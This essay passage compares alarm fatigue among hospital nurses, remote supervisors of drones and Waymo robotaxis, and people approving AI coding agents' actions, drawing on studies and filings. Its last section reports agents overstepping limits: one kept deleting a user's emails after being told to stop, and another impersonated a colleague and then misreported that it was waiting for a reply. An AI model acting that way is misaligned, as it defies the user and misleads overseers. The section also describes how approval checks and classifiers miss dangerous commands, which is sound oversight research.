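At 187 audible alarms per bed per day, each patient accounts for 1.3 alarms every ten minutes. A nurse with two patients gets 2.6, a rate that the process industries' guide describes as possibly over-demanding as a long-term average. This comparison understates the demand on nurses, because a refinery operator sits in front of the alarm list and a nurse may have to walk to another room. Nurses also hear the alarms of their colleagues' patients. At the same rate per bed, a full 16-bed unit would produce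 a new alarm every 29 seconds on average.

Four nurse-researchers examined all 12,671 alarms of six kinds that warn of abnormal heart rhythms, and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, because most of the monitor's recordings of that patient's heartbeat were too weak for it to detect. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too. Only 32% of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, were judged false. The six kinds made up about 3% of the audible alarms, so 88.8% is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate for all audible alarms.

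Another patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135. The hospital's standard alarm threshold was 130, while the manufacturer's was 150. Nobody adjusted the hospital's setting, and over six days the monitor raised 15,433 alarms for the fast heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, a combined average of 211 an hour.

### Response times after nuisance alarms

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues tested whether non-actionable alarms slow nurses down. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By this standard, 87% of the alarms about patients'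 conditions in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward were non-actionable.

The researchers then took the alarms that might signal an emergency and sounded when no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. A statistical model gave these response times:

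| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Nurses took two to three times as long to respond after the most alarms as after the fewest, unlike the air traffic controllers, whose responses were no worse at facilities with more false alerts. The estimates for the highest group are rough because they are based on 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the differences between the upper two groups were not statistically significant. On the ward, the median observed response time was slightly shorter in the highest group than in the lowest. The slowdown there came from the slowest responses, as nurses responded to three-quarters of new alarms within 18 minutes after few earlier alarms but took 58 minutes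 to do so after many.

The study was too small to adjust for the nurse's workload or the patient's age and illness. A busy nurse may respond slowly for reasons unrelated to earlier alarms. Slow responses could also cause more alarms, since a loose sensor keeps setting them off until somebody reattaches it. Four of the nurses said they responded faster because of the cameras.

### Too busy or no longer convinced

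A larger study at the same hospital, published in 2017, adjusted for several of these factors. It covered 100 children and 38 nurses on one unit. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or one in 235. At a minute each, a nurse would spend almost four hours answering alarms to find one that mattered. This time the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, but other factors did:

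| Faster responses | Slower responses |
|---|---|
| Nurse had one patient: 3.5 minutes | Nurse had several: 10.6 minutes |
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Any other alarm: 10.4 minutes |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention: 5.5 minutes | They had not: 10.7 minutes |
| Nurse had under a year's experience: 4.4 minutes | A year or more: 8.8 minutes |
| No family in the room: 6.3 minutes | Family present: 11.7 minutes |

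The new result weakens the first study's finding for wards but does not refute the one for intensive care, where the effect was clearer.

The difference between having one patient and having several is what we would expect if alarms waited in a queue for the nurse. At a minute each, eighty alarms in two hours from a single child would take up two-thirds of a nurse's time. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* cites an estimate that intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms. However, a nurse with only one patient also has more reason to hurry, because hospitals tend to assign nurses a single patient when that patient is very ill. Responses also became slightly slower with each hour of the shift, which suggests tiredness.

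The slower responses of experienced nurses are harder to explain by queueing, unless those nurses had heavier workloads. Nurses may instead learn over months and years how seldom an alarm matters. If so, two more hours of useless alarms would change little, which could be why the second study found no effect of recent exposure. Nurses also responded faster to patients who had already needed help, which fits this explanation.

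The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses still answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. If nurses had taken alarms in order of arrival, the important ones would have waited as long as the rest. The hospital concludes that its nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. That is encouraging, but the average covers at most 50 actionable alarms and could hide a late response to one of them.

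It remains unclear how the presence of relatives affects nurses' responses to alarms. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, many nurses in a neonatal unit reported responding faster when parents were present, but a nurse may respond more slowly if they expect a parent to call for help.

If queueing causes most of the delay, hospitals should add nurses or relieve them of other work. They could also shorten the handling time by telling nurses what each alarm is for. In the 2015 study, the message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse had to go and look. If nurses have instead learned to distrust alarms, extra staff will distrust them too, and the hospital has to raise the share of alarms that matter. Removing nuisance alarms helps in either case, so it is the safest first step. To test which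 explanation is right, a hospital could add a nurse on some shifts without changing the alarms. If response times stayed the same, workload would be an unlikely cause.

### Delays, thresholds and fresh electrodes

A short delay before an alarm sounds eliminates alarms for problems that end by themselves within that time. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 94% of the unit's blood-oxygen alarms were low priority and that two-thirds of these ended before anyone silenced them, though staff may have helped the baby in some cases. Drew and colleagues cite Welch's finding that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could cut alarms by 70%. Welch used past recordings, so the analysis could not show whether the longer delay would harm patients. Ten extra seconds hardly matter on a ward where the typical response takes ten minutes, but they matter more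 for lethal heart rhythms, which nurses answered in just over a minute.

The San Francisco records included 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, excluding those from a patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm. Only 25 episodes lasted ten seconds or more, so delaying the alarm by ten seconds would have removed 85% of the alarms. Twelve episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all were life-threatening. Drew and colleagues therefore rejected a 30-second delay as too extreme.

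Changing a threshold can help a lot with one patient. A limit of 150 would have stopped most of the 15,433 heart-rate alarms in San Francisco. Drew and colleagues want monitors to suggest such changes, because nurses often leave the standard settings in place. At the children's hospital in the 2015 study, nurses also needed a doctor's order to change them. But staff may keep raising the limit for a patient who is slowly getting worse, so somebody has to judge whether the high reading is acceptable.

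Changing a standard alarm setting affects every patient, but changing one setting at a time may only slightly reduce the number of alarms. After the count, the San Francisco hospital silenced an alarm that was false in 95% of cases and signaled a heart rhythm that needs no treatment. It expected the change to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, about 1% of the total, and so lower the daily number per bed from 187 to about 185.

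Replacing electrodes every day is meant to keep worn or loose ones from distorting the signal. Drew and colleagues doubted that this would prevent many false rhythm alarms, since only 9% of them had a poor signal and many came from ordinary movement, such as brushing teeth. Fresh electrodes might do more to reduce technical alarms, which report loose sensors and similar faults. About a fifth of the technical alarms in San Francisco were audible, and these made up some 43% of all audible alarms, though electrodes caused only some of the technical ones.

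Johansson and colleagues cite studies in which adjusting thresholds and preparing the skin under the electrodes cut heart-related alarms by 9% to 50%. Hospitals often introduce several of these measures together, so it is hard to tell which one worked. A lower count is also weak evidence of safety unless researchers check what happened to the patients. In 2014, Drew and colleagues were running a randomised trial that looked for harm. It combined a 20-second delay for blood-oxygen alarms with a lower threshold, 88% instead of 90%, so it could measure only the combined effect of the two changes.

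Training alone seems to achieve less. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that intensive-care nurses handled effectively rose from 39% to 47% after they received a manual. More than half of alarms still got an ineffective response, such as silencing the alarm without finding the cause. The study compared responses before and after the nurses received the manual, so something else may have contributed to the change.

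### What accreditation requires

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert on alarm safety in 2013 and made it a national goal the following year. Its current rule is in *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reports that the new chapter added no requirements.

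A hospital must identify its most important alarms, considering the danger to patients if nobody responds and whether an alarm only adds to the noise. It must then have written policies on suitable settings, how staff monitor and respond to alarms, when an alarm may be changed or switched off, and who has the authority to do so. These requirements cover each setting separately and make nobody responsible for the total number of alarms.

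The rule sets no maximum alarm rate. The Joint Commission gives no reason, but the evidence would make a number hard to defend. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. Measured handling times support the refinery limit for upsets, but a nurse's handling time depends on how ill the patients are and how far apart their rooms are. A hospital could also meet a limit by switching off useful alarms, much as the FAA reduced nuisance alerts at Guam by restricting the warning system.

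These objections apply to a single national number. A hospital can still count the alarms each nurse receives, time the responses and set its own limit. Since January 2026 a separate goal has required an "adequate number" of nurses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Defining moment’ for nursing*. But the alarm rule does not require a count per nurse, so a hospital can comply without knowing whether its nurses receive two alarms an hour or twenty.

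## One person supervising many vehicles

Vehicles that run the same software can all need help for the same reason at the same moment, unlike a nurse's patients, who usually need help for separate reasons. The standard estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise, called fan-out, does not account for this. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests for human confirmation faster than its staff could answer them. Taxis stood at junctions while they waited, and one stopped taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

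### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out compares the handling time of each intervention with the neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can run alone before its performance becomes unacceptable.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ handling time + 1

If a vehicle can run alone for ten minutes and each intervention takes one minute, the supervisor can help ten other vehicles before the first needs help again. Fan-out is therefore eleven. This leaves the supervisor no free time and works only if the vehicles need help one at a time. If all eleven need help at once, the last one waits ten minutes for the supervisor.

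Requests usually come neither in perfect turn nor all together. The table below shows what happens if the vehicles are independent and both times vary randomly around the same averages:

| Vehicles | Share of time supervisor is busy | Vehicles running, on average | Average wait for help | Longest wait if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 4.4 | 0.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 8 | 66% | 6.6 | 1.1 minutes | 7 minutes |
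| 11 | 84% | 8.4 | 2.1 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 15 | 96% | 9.6 | 4.6 minutes | 14 minutes |

A vehicle that is already waiting doesn't send another request, so the backlog can't grow without limit, unlike in the simple queue formula. Instead, more vehicles sit idle. Increasing the fleet from eleven vehicles to fifteen adds little more than one to the number running.

### Waiting for a supervisor who hasn't noticed

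Researchers devised fan-out for robots on the ground. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, applied it to drones and added the time a vehicle spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (handling time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't realised that it needs help. In the example, an average wait of one minute lowers fan-out from eleven to six, and a wait of three minutes lowers it to between three and four. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a particular person can manage.

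When supervisors switch vehicles, they also need time to recall where the new one was going and work out what has gone wrong. Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of the handling time. They could not measure it separately because their software recorded when a person selected a drone but not when the person understood its situation. A company that times its staff on one vehicle at a time leaves out this switching time, so it will underestimate how long they take when they switch between several.

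To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine of the participants were officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen. Three people used each of four displays:

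- a table of times and targets
- a timeline with the same information
- a timeline that also pointed out busy periods ahead and recommended changes
- a timeline with a computer that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds

Delays from problems a participant had not noticed averaged 264 seconds, while delays from one drone waiting behind another averaged 35 seconds. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all delay in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured delays for the harder sessions into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The same drop would reduce a capacity of eleven vehicles to between four and seven.

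Surprisingly, users of the display that recommended changes left drones waiting in the queue longer in the harder sessions than users of the plain timeline did. Whenever they had a free moment, they tried to smooth out busy periods that the computer had predicted, and they lost track of drones that already needed help.

Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. Because everyone supervised four drones, the experiment did not test how performance changes as the number grows. The reduced capacities were calculated with the formula rather than measured with fewer drones. The evidence that people often fail to notice a problem is stronger, because it came from direct timing and this failure was the largest source of delay in both kinds of session.

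Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies, including one by Cummings and Guerlain, in which performance dropped markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. EUROCONTROL uses the same percentage for air traffic controllers, though the two figures may not cover the same tasks. The supervisor in the table would be busy more than 70% of the time with nine vehicles, two fewer than the simple fan-out.

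Later work also finds that the simple formula overestimates how many robots one person can supervise. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, attributes this to variables that mix the robot's abilities with the person's behavior. For example, if an engineer measures neglect time as the time between interventions, a distracted supervisor will make the robot look more capable of running alone.

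### Too little to do

Giving each supervisor fewer vehicles reduces waiting but can leave the supervisor with too little to do. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose awareness through boredom and complacency when workload is low, as well as through overload when it is high. Either way, they may take seconds or minutes to realise that a vehicle needs attention. In the earlier example, a supervisor with two vehicles would be busy 18% of the time. Fan-out treats the other 82% as spare capacity, although the supervisor may have stopped paying attention for some of it.

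The drone experiment hints at this. The most automated display left participants the least to do, yet unnoticed problems still helped lower their predicted capacity by 36%. The sessions lasted only half an hour and included at least seven changes of plan, so they can't show what happens during a long, uneventful shift.

Driverless-car companies avoid part of the problem by having the vehicle send a request, so remote staff don't have to watch every car to spot the one in trouble. But staff still have to be alert when a request arrives, and a car won't send one if its software hasn't detected a problem.

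Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator in a letter that its remote specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from the desk, are trained on fatigue, and have limits on personal devices and irrelevant conversation. These rules address tiredness and distraction, but they could also make a quiet night shift duller. The letter includes no figures on how quickly specialists respond after hours with few requests.

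### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The agent advises but does not steer, and the car stays stopped until the agent replies.

The timeline below combines two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, one by Waymo (2026) and the other from the city's transport agency, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

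| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.00 | First traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 14.20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation behind the power cut find a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 15.00 | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17.00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
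| 17.14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 17.55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18.00 to 20.00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Many cars stopped more than once, so some news reports were wrong to describe this as 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to collect the car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks and two by the emergency services.

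According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. Waymo also attributes some of the stops to ordinary congestion. The car at the substation was in the way almost three hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog does not explain every blocked street.

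Nobody outside the company knows how long the requests waited. In its filing, Waymo says only that the answers were slower than usual. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to disclose how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). The count of 1,593 covers cars that stood still for at least two minutes, but it doesn't show how much longer each stop lasted.

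### How one backlog fed another

Waymo's shortage of staff also took up the time of the city's emergency dispatchers, who were already busy. They answered 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than usual, mostly unrelated to driverless cars. To get stopped Waymos moved, they also made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders. Those calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, and SFMTA believes the dispatchers spent a large majority of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

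The hotline, which was also the city's main way of telling Waymo that its cars were in the way, failed too. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed its answers to both the hotline and the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually telephoned the chief executive to ask for the streets to be cleared. Similarly, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total, and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor.

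Stopped cars made other requests harder to resolve. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent can tell a blocked car that it may proceed, but it can't move until the car blocking it does. Agents can treat each car as a separate case on an ordinary day, but in a jam somebody has to decide which car to free first.

The effects reached other traffic too. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a stopped Waymo blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency says its records understate the problem because staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork. It also accepts that it can't easily separate the harm done by stranded cars from that done by the power cut.

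### Why the surge caught Waymo out

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation largely supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and the requests had worked in smaller power cuts. But each new car could add a request during a power cut. If a fleet grows tenfold and the rule stays the same, a power cut that once produced 50 requests will produce 500.

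Waymo was also slow to respond to the surge, suspending service about 55 minutes after requests began to rise. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company did not cancel trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco (2026) adds that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Given those estimates, waiting for the lights to come back would have seemed reasonable even as the backlog grew.

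Reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended its service. Many cars probably still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a place to park. Air traffic managers can hold flights at the gate before they enter a crowded sector. Waymo could hold back new trips, but its cars were already in the affected streets, so it needed to act before the requests peaked.

### Fewer requests, noticed sooner

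Waymo has since set up internal alerts for a sudden increase in requests about dead signals. These address the time before anyone notices a problem, which Cummings and Mitchell found to be the most damaging delay. An agent who answers one car after another may not realise that hundreds of them have the same problem, because each request looks ordinary by itself.

The company can also tell its cars that a region has a blackout, so that they ask for confirmation less often there. This resembles suppressing alarms by operating mode in a refinery, and it has the same weakness. Waymo introduced the confirmations so that a person would check some crossings, and with fewer confirmations the cars have to judge more crossings alone. The company says its cars recognise dead signals confidently in most contexts, but it has not published results comparing the safety of crossings with and without a confirmation.

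Both measures are aimed at power cuts. An earthquake could close roads, start fires and bring down the phone network, and the cars might send requests unrelated to traffic signals. Waymo told the hearing that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It could not say how many people it had added.

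### Vehicles per remote agent

Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. By the simple formula, each car would have to run alone for 42 minutes for every minute of help. To keep the agents below 70% utilisation, each car could need a minute of help no more than about once an hour. The true requirement is looser because some of the cars are parked or charging at any time.

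Seventy agents who share one queue also do better than 70 agents with 43 assigned cars each, because any free agent can answer a request. Sharing evens out random bunching of requests, but it doesn't help when the total number of requests exceeds what all 70 can handle.

Human Progress (2026) takes the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without help. That is a reasonable conclusion about an average day. The site also reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. The two ratios are hard to compare because a Chinese safety operator may have had to watch the vehicles continuously, whereas a Waymo agent only answers requests.

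Calculating how busy the agents are would also require the number of requests. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies for that number in February 2026, and none disclosed it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Aurora answered a question about its ratio of operators to vehicles but did not give the ratio. May Mobility objected that companies measure these rates differently and that publishing them could mislead. That would be a reason to agree on a common measure, and without one the public has only the ratio.

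About half of Waymo's agents work abroad, and city legislators in San Francisco asked whether people in the Philippines could judge conditions in the city. Waymo replied that location had played no part in the delays. The figures in Markey's report support this, but only on signal speed. Signals took 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an agent abroad, compared with 150 milliseconds for an agent in the United States. The extra tenth of a second adds little to a two-minute wait, though it could matter in a fast-changing situation.

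Pressing agents to answer faster risks more mistakes. Markey's report describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo had told the senator that its software can reject an agent's suggestion, but the software did not reject this one. The report does not describe how busy the agent was.

### What regulators have asked for

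California divides the regulation of driverless cars between two agencies. As CPUC (2026) explains in a letter about Waymo's service, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission sets the conditions for carrying paying passengers. San Francisco has little say over either agency's decisions.

In January 2026 a judge at the commission asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. The company at first claimed that its data on stops were confidential. Three weeks later it released the total but not the durations. San Francisco wants the commission to publish the number, length and location of such stops. It has also asked that every company write an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet, consult the city on it and test it in exercises. The city argues that the danger grows with the number of vehicles,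 and the growth in Waymo's requests supports this.

KQED reports that a California law passed in 2024, AB 1777, requires companies from 1 July 2026 to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. On 20 December a dispatcher's longest call lasted more than a hundred times that. A limit on waiting time is a better rule than a fixed ratio of staff to vehicles, because a company can meet it by hiring people or by reducing the number of calls. But the law covers only the phone line, not requests from the cars themselves. Firefighters also told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stopped car, so a quick answer may not clear the road.

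There are no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey has called for federal oversight. Missy Cummings, who ran the drone experiments and now works at George Mason University, said the power cut showed the need for regulation (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

### Staffing for a shared cause

Waymo has not published its request rate or handling time, so those two numbers are invented here, while the fleet and staff sizes are real. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help an hour after its last answer, and each answer takes one minute. The cars then send about 50 requests a minute, which keeps 70 agents busy about 71% of the time.

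Now a power cut affects 829 of the cars, and each of these needs help after ten minutes of driving instead of an hour. Requests rise to about 119 a minute, or 170% of what the agents can handle. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the request rate falls as the backlog grows. The backlog levels off when the average wait is about ten minutes, with roughly half of the 829 cars standing still at any moment. If the agents take requests in order of arrival, cars in other cities wait just as long.

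Returning to 70% utilisation would take about 170 agents. On a normal day they would have work for less than a third of their shift, which is expensive and again raises the problem of attention fading when little happens. If the company called in the extra hundred only when needed, they would have to arrive before the queue built up. In San Francisco, service was suspended less than an hour after requests began to rise.

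Staffing for average demand, even with a comfortable reserve, therefore doesn't cover a surge in requests from a shared cause. The 30% of spare time in this example would absorb ordinary bunching, but the power cut more than doubles the number of requests. Reducing requests helps only if the reduction is large. If the cars in the affected area sent half as many requests, the workload would still be 111% of the agents' capacity.

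The remaining option is to make waiting less harmful. Aurora says that if no specialist answers, its truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This follows the principle HSE set out after Milford Haven, that safety should not depend on an operator's response. The principle is harder to apply in a city, where a car may find no space at the kerb and may need help to reach one. But if a car could clear the junction before asking for help, it could wait ten minutes for an answer without blocking the road.

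## People approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent that stops to ask for permission usually does no harm while it waits, whereas a driverless car that stops at a junction blocks the road. Overload therefore shows up mainly as careless answers rather than a queue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests. In a company experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands among the requests they reviewed. They did worse after many requests but did badly from the start, so workload explains only part of the problem.

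### When an agent has to ask

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model plans the next step. The software can also pause at a checkpoint and wait for a person.

Developers place these checkpoints differently. By default, Claude Code could read files freely but asked for approval before changing one or running most commands, as Anthropic explained when it introduced the agent's sandbox. A sandbox is a restricted area of the computer that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox and asks for approval before going beyond it. According to OpenAI, the usual triggers include a blocked network connection, an edit outside the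 permitted folders and a visit to a new website.

A person can also check the work afterwards. Programming agents often submit a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a reviewer approves, comments on or sends back before they become part of the software.

Telling an agent to ask before acting does not guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who gave an agent this instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and continued after she told it to stop.

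### Which quantities anyone has measured

The quantities from the older cases all have counterparts here, but the published figures cover only some of them:

| Quantity | Meaning for an agent's supervisor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate | Approval requests or flagged actions in ten minutes | Anthropic mentions dozens or hundreds of decisions a day |
| Handling time | Time to work out what an action would do, and decide | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a figure for real use |
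| Predictive value | Share of requests that a person ought to refuse | Users refuse 3%, which may be too few or too many |
| Peak load | Most requests at one time, with several agents running | No figure |

Handling time is hard to estimate because an action can look harmless by itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed an address from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who had to approve that message would have seen a polite question to a colleague. Spotting the mistake would have required knowing what the agent had done earlier, and catching up takes time, as it does for someone switching between drones.

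Figures from OpenAI allow a rough estimate of the load. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the company's internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed permission to leave the sandbox. Suppose an agent takes six actions a minute and each request takes a minute to judge. One agent then sends about four requests in ten minutes and takes up 43% of its supervisor's time. Two agents take up 86%, and three would need 130%. As with remotely supervised vehicles, the backlog can't exceed the number of agents. But with three agents, one or more are always idle, which puts pressure on the supervisor to decide faster.

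### Ten thousand false flags

A developer can have a filter flag suspicious actions for review instead of asking a person to approve every action. Because dangerous actions are rare, most of what the filter flags will be harmless. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it will produce 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. At one minute each, these take 167 hours to review, or more than four weeks of full-time work.

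Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing most approval requests with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block each action. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work, a quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5%. A slower check of the blocked actions reduced this to 0.4%.

The table converts these rates, and OpenAI's, into review time:

| What a person would review | Items per million actions | Time at one minute each |
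|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000,000 | 16,667 hours |
| False flags from Anthropic's first check | 85,000 | 1,417 hours |
| Every action that leaves OpenAI's sandbox | 72,000 | 1,200 hours |
| False flags at 1% | 10,000 | 167 hours |
| False flags after Anthropic's second check | 4,000 | 67 hours |
| Requests left after OpenAI's automatic review | 300 | 5 hours |

The companies' users and settings differ, so only the large differences between rows mean much. In auto mode, when an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task. The system prompts a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

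The lower false-flag rate came with more misses. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped what the user wanted. The first check alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two checks together missed 17%.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Careful users could still approve 97% of requests, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% were harmless. Anthropic infers carelessness partly by comparing this rate with the rate for plans, which Claude Code sometimes presents for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans. This suggests that people read a question when it seems worth reading, although they may reject a plan only because they prefer another design.

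Users' efforts to avoid approval requests are better evidence that there are too many. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in Python or a similar language, which allows nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had also allowed every command that began with "python". Pilots who fly low among mountains mute their terrain alerts for much the same reason.

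The Decoder reports, based on Anthropic's data, that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to more than 40% as they gain experience. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users therefore seem to watch the agent instead of approving each action, which requires them to stay attentive while nothing goes wrong.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

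Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do programming tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode allowed only six of the commands that the testers refused. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, slightly more than the 89.0% that auto mode blocked alone.

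Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. This is the most direct evidence that people approving agents' actions get worse at it as they handle more requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been people who had clicked fastest all along.

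Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed so many commands early in a session. If they had all stayed that alert throughout, they would still have missed five commands in six. Many had probably learned before the experiment that such requests are nearly always harmless, as experienced nurses seem to learn about monitor alarms. If so, a break or a lighter load would help only a little.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so ordinary users may be more careful. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and used the result to justify a change it wanted to make. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for modest bias to explain, but an independent repeat would be useful. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant requests make people careless, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

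Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

### Fewer requests and more approvals

Yan tested people without a software background on everyday tasks such as email and purchases. All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second relied on a machine reviewer. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading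 private information.

The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9 but weakened protection. People with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach (margin of error ±12 points) than people asked to approve every action. The rules did not reliably save time once the time spent setting them was included.

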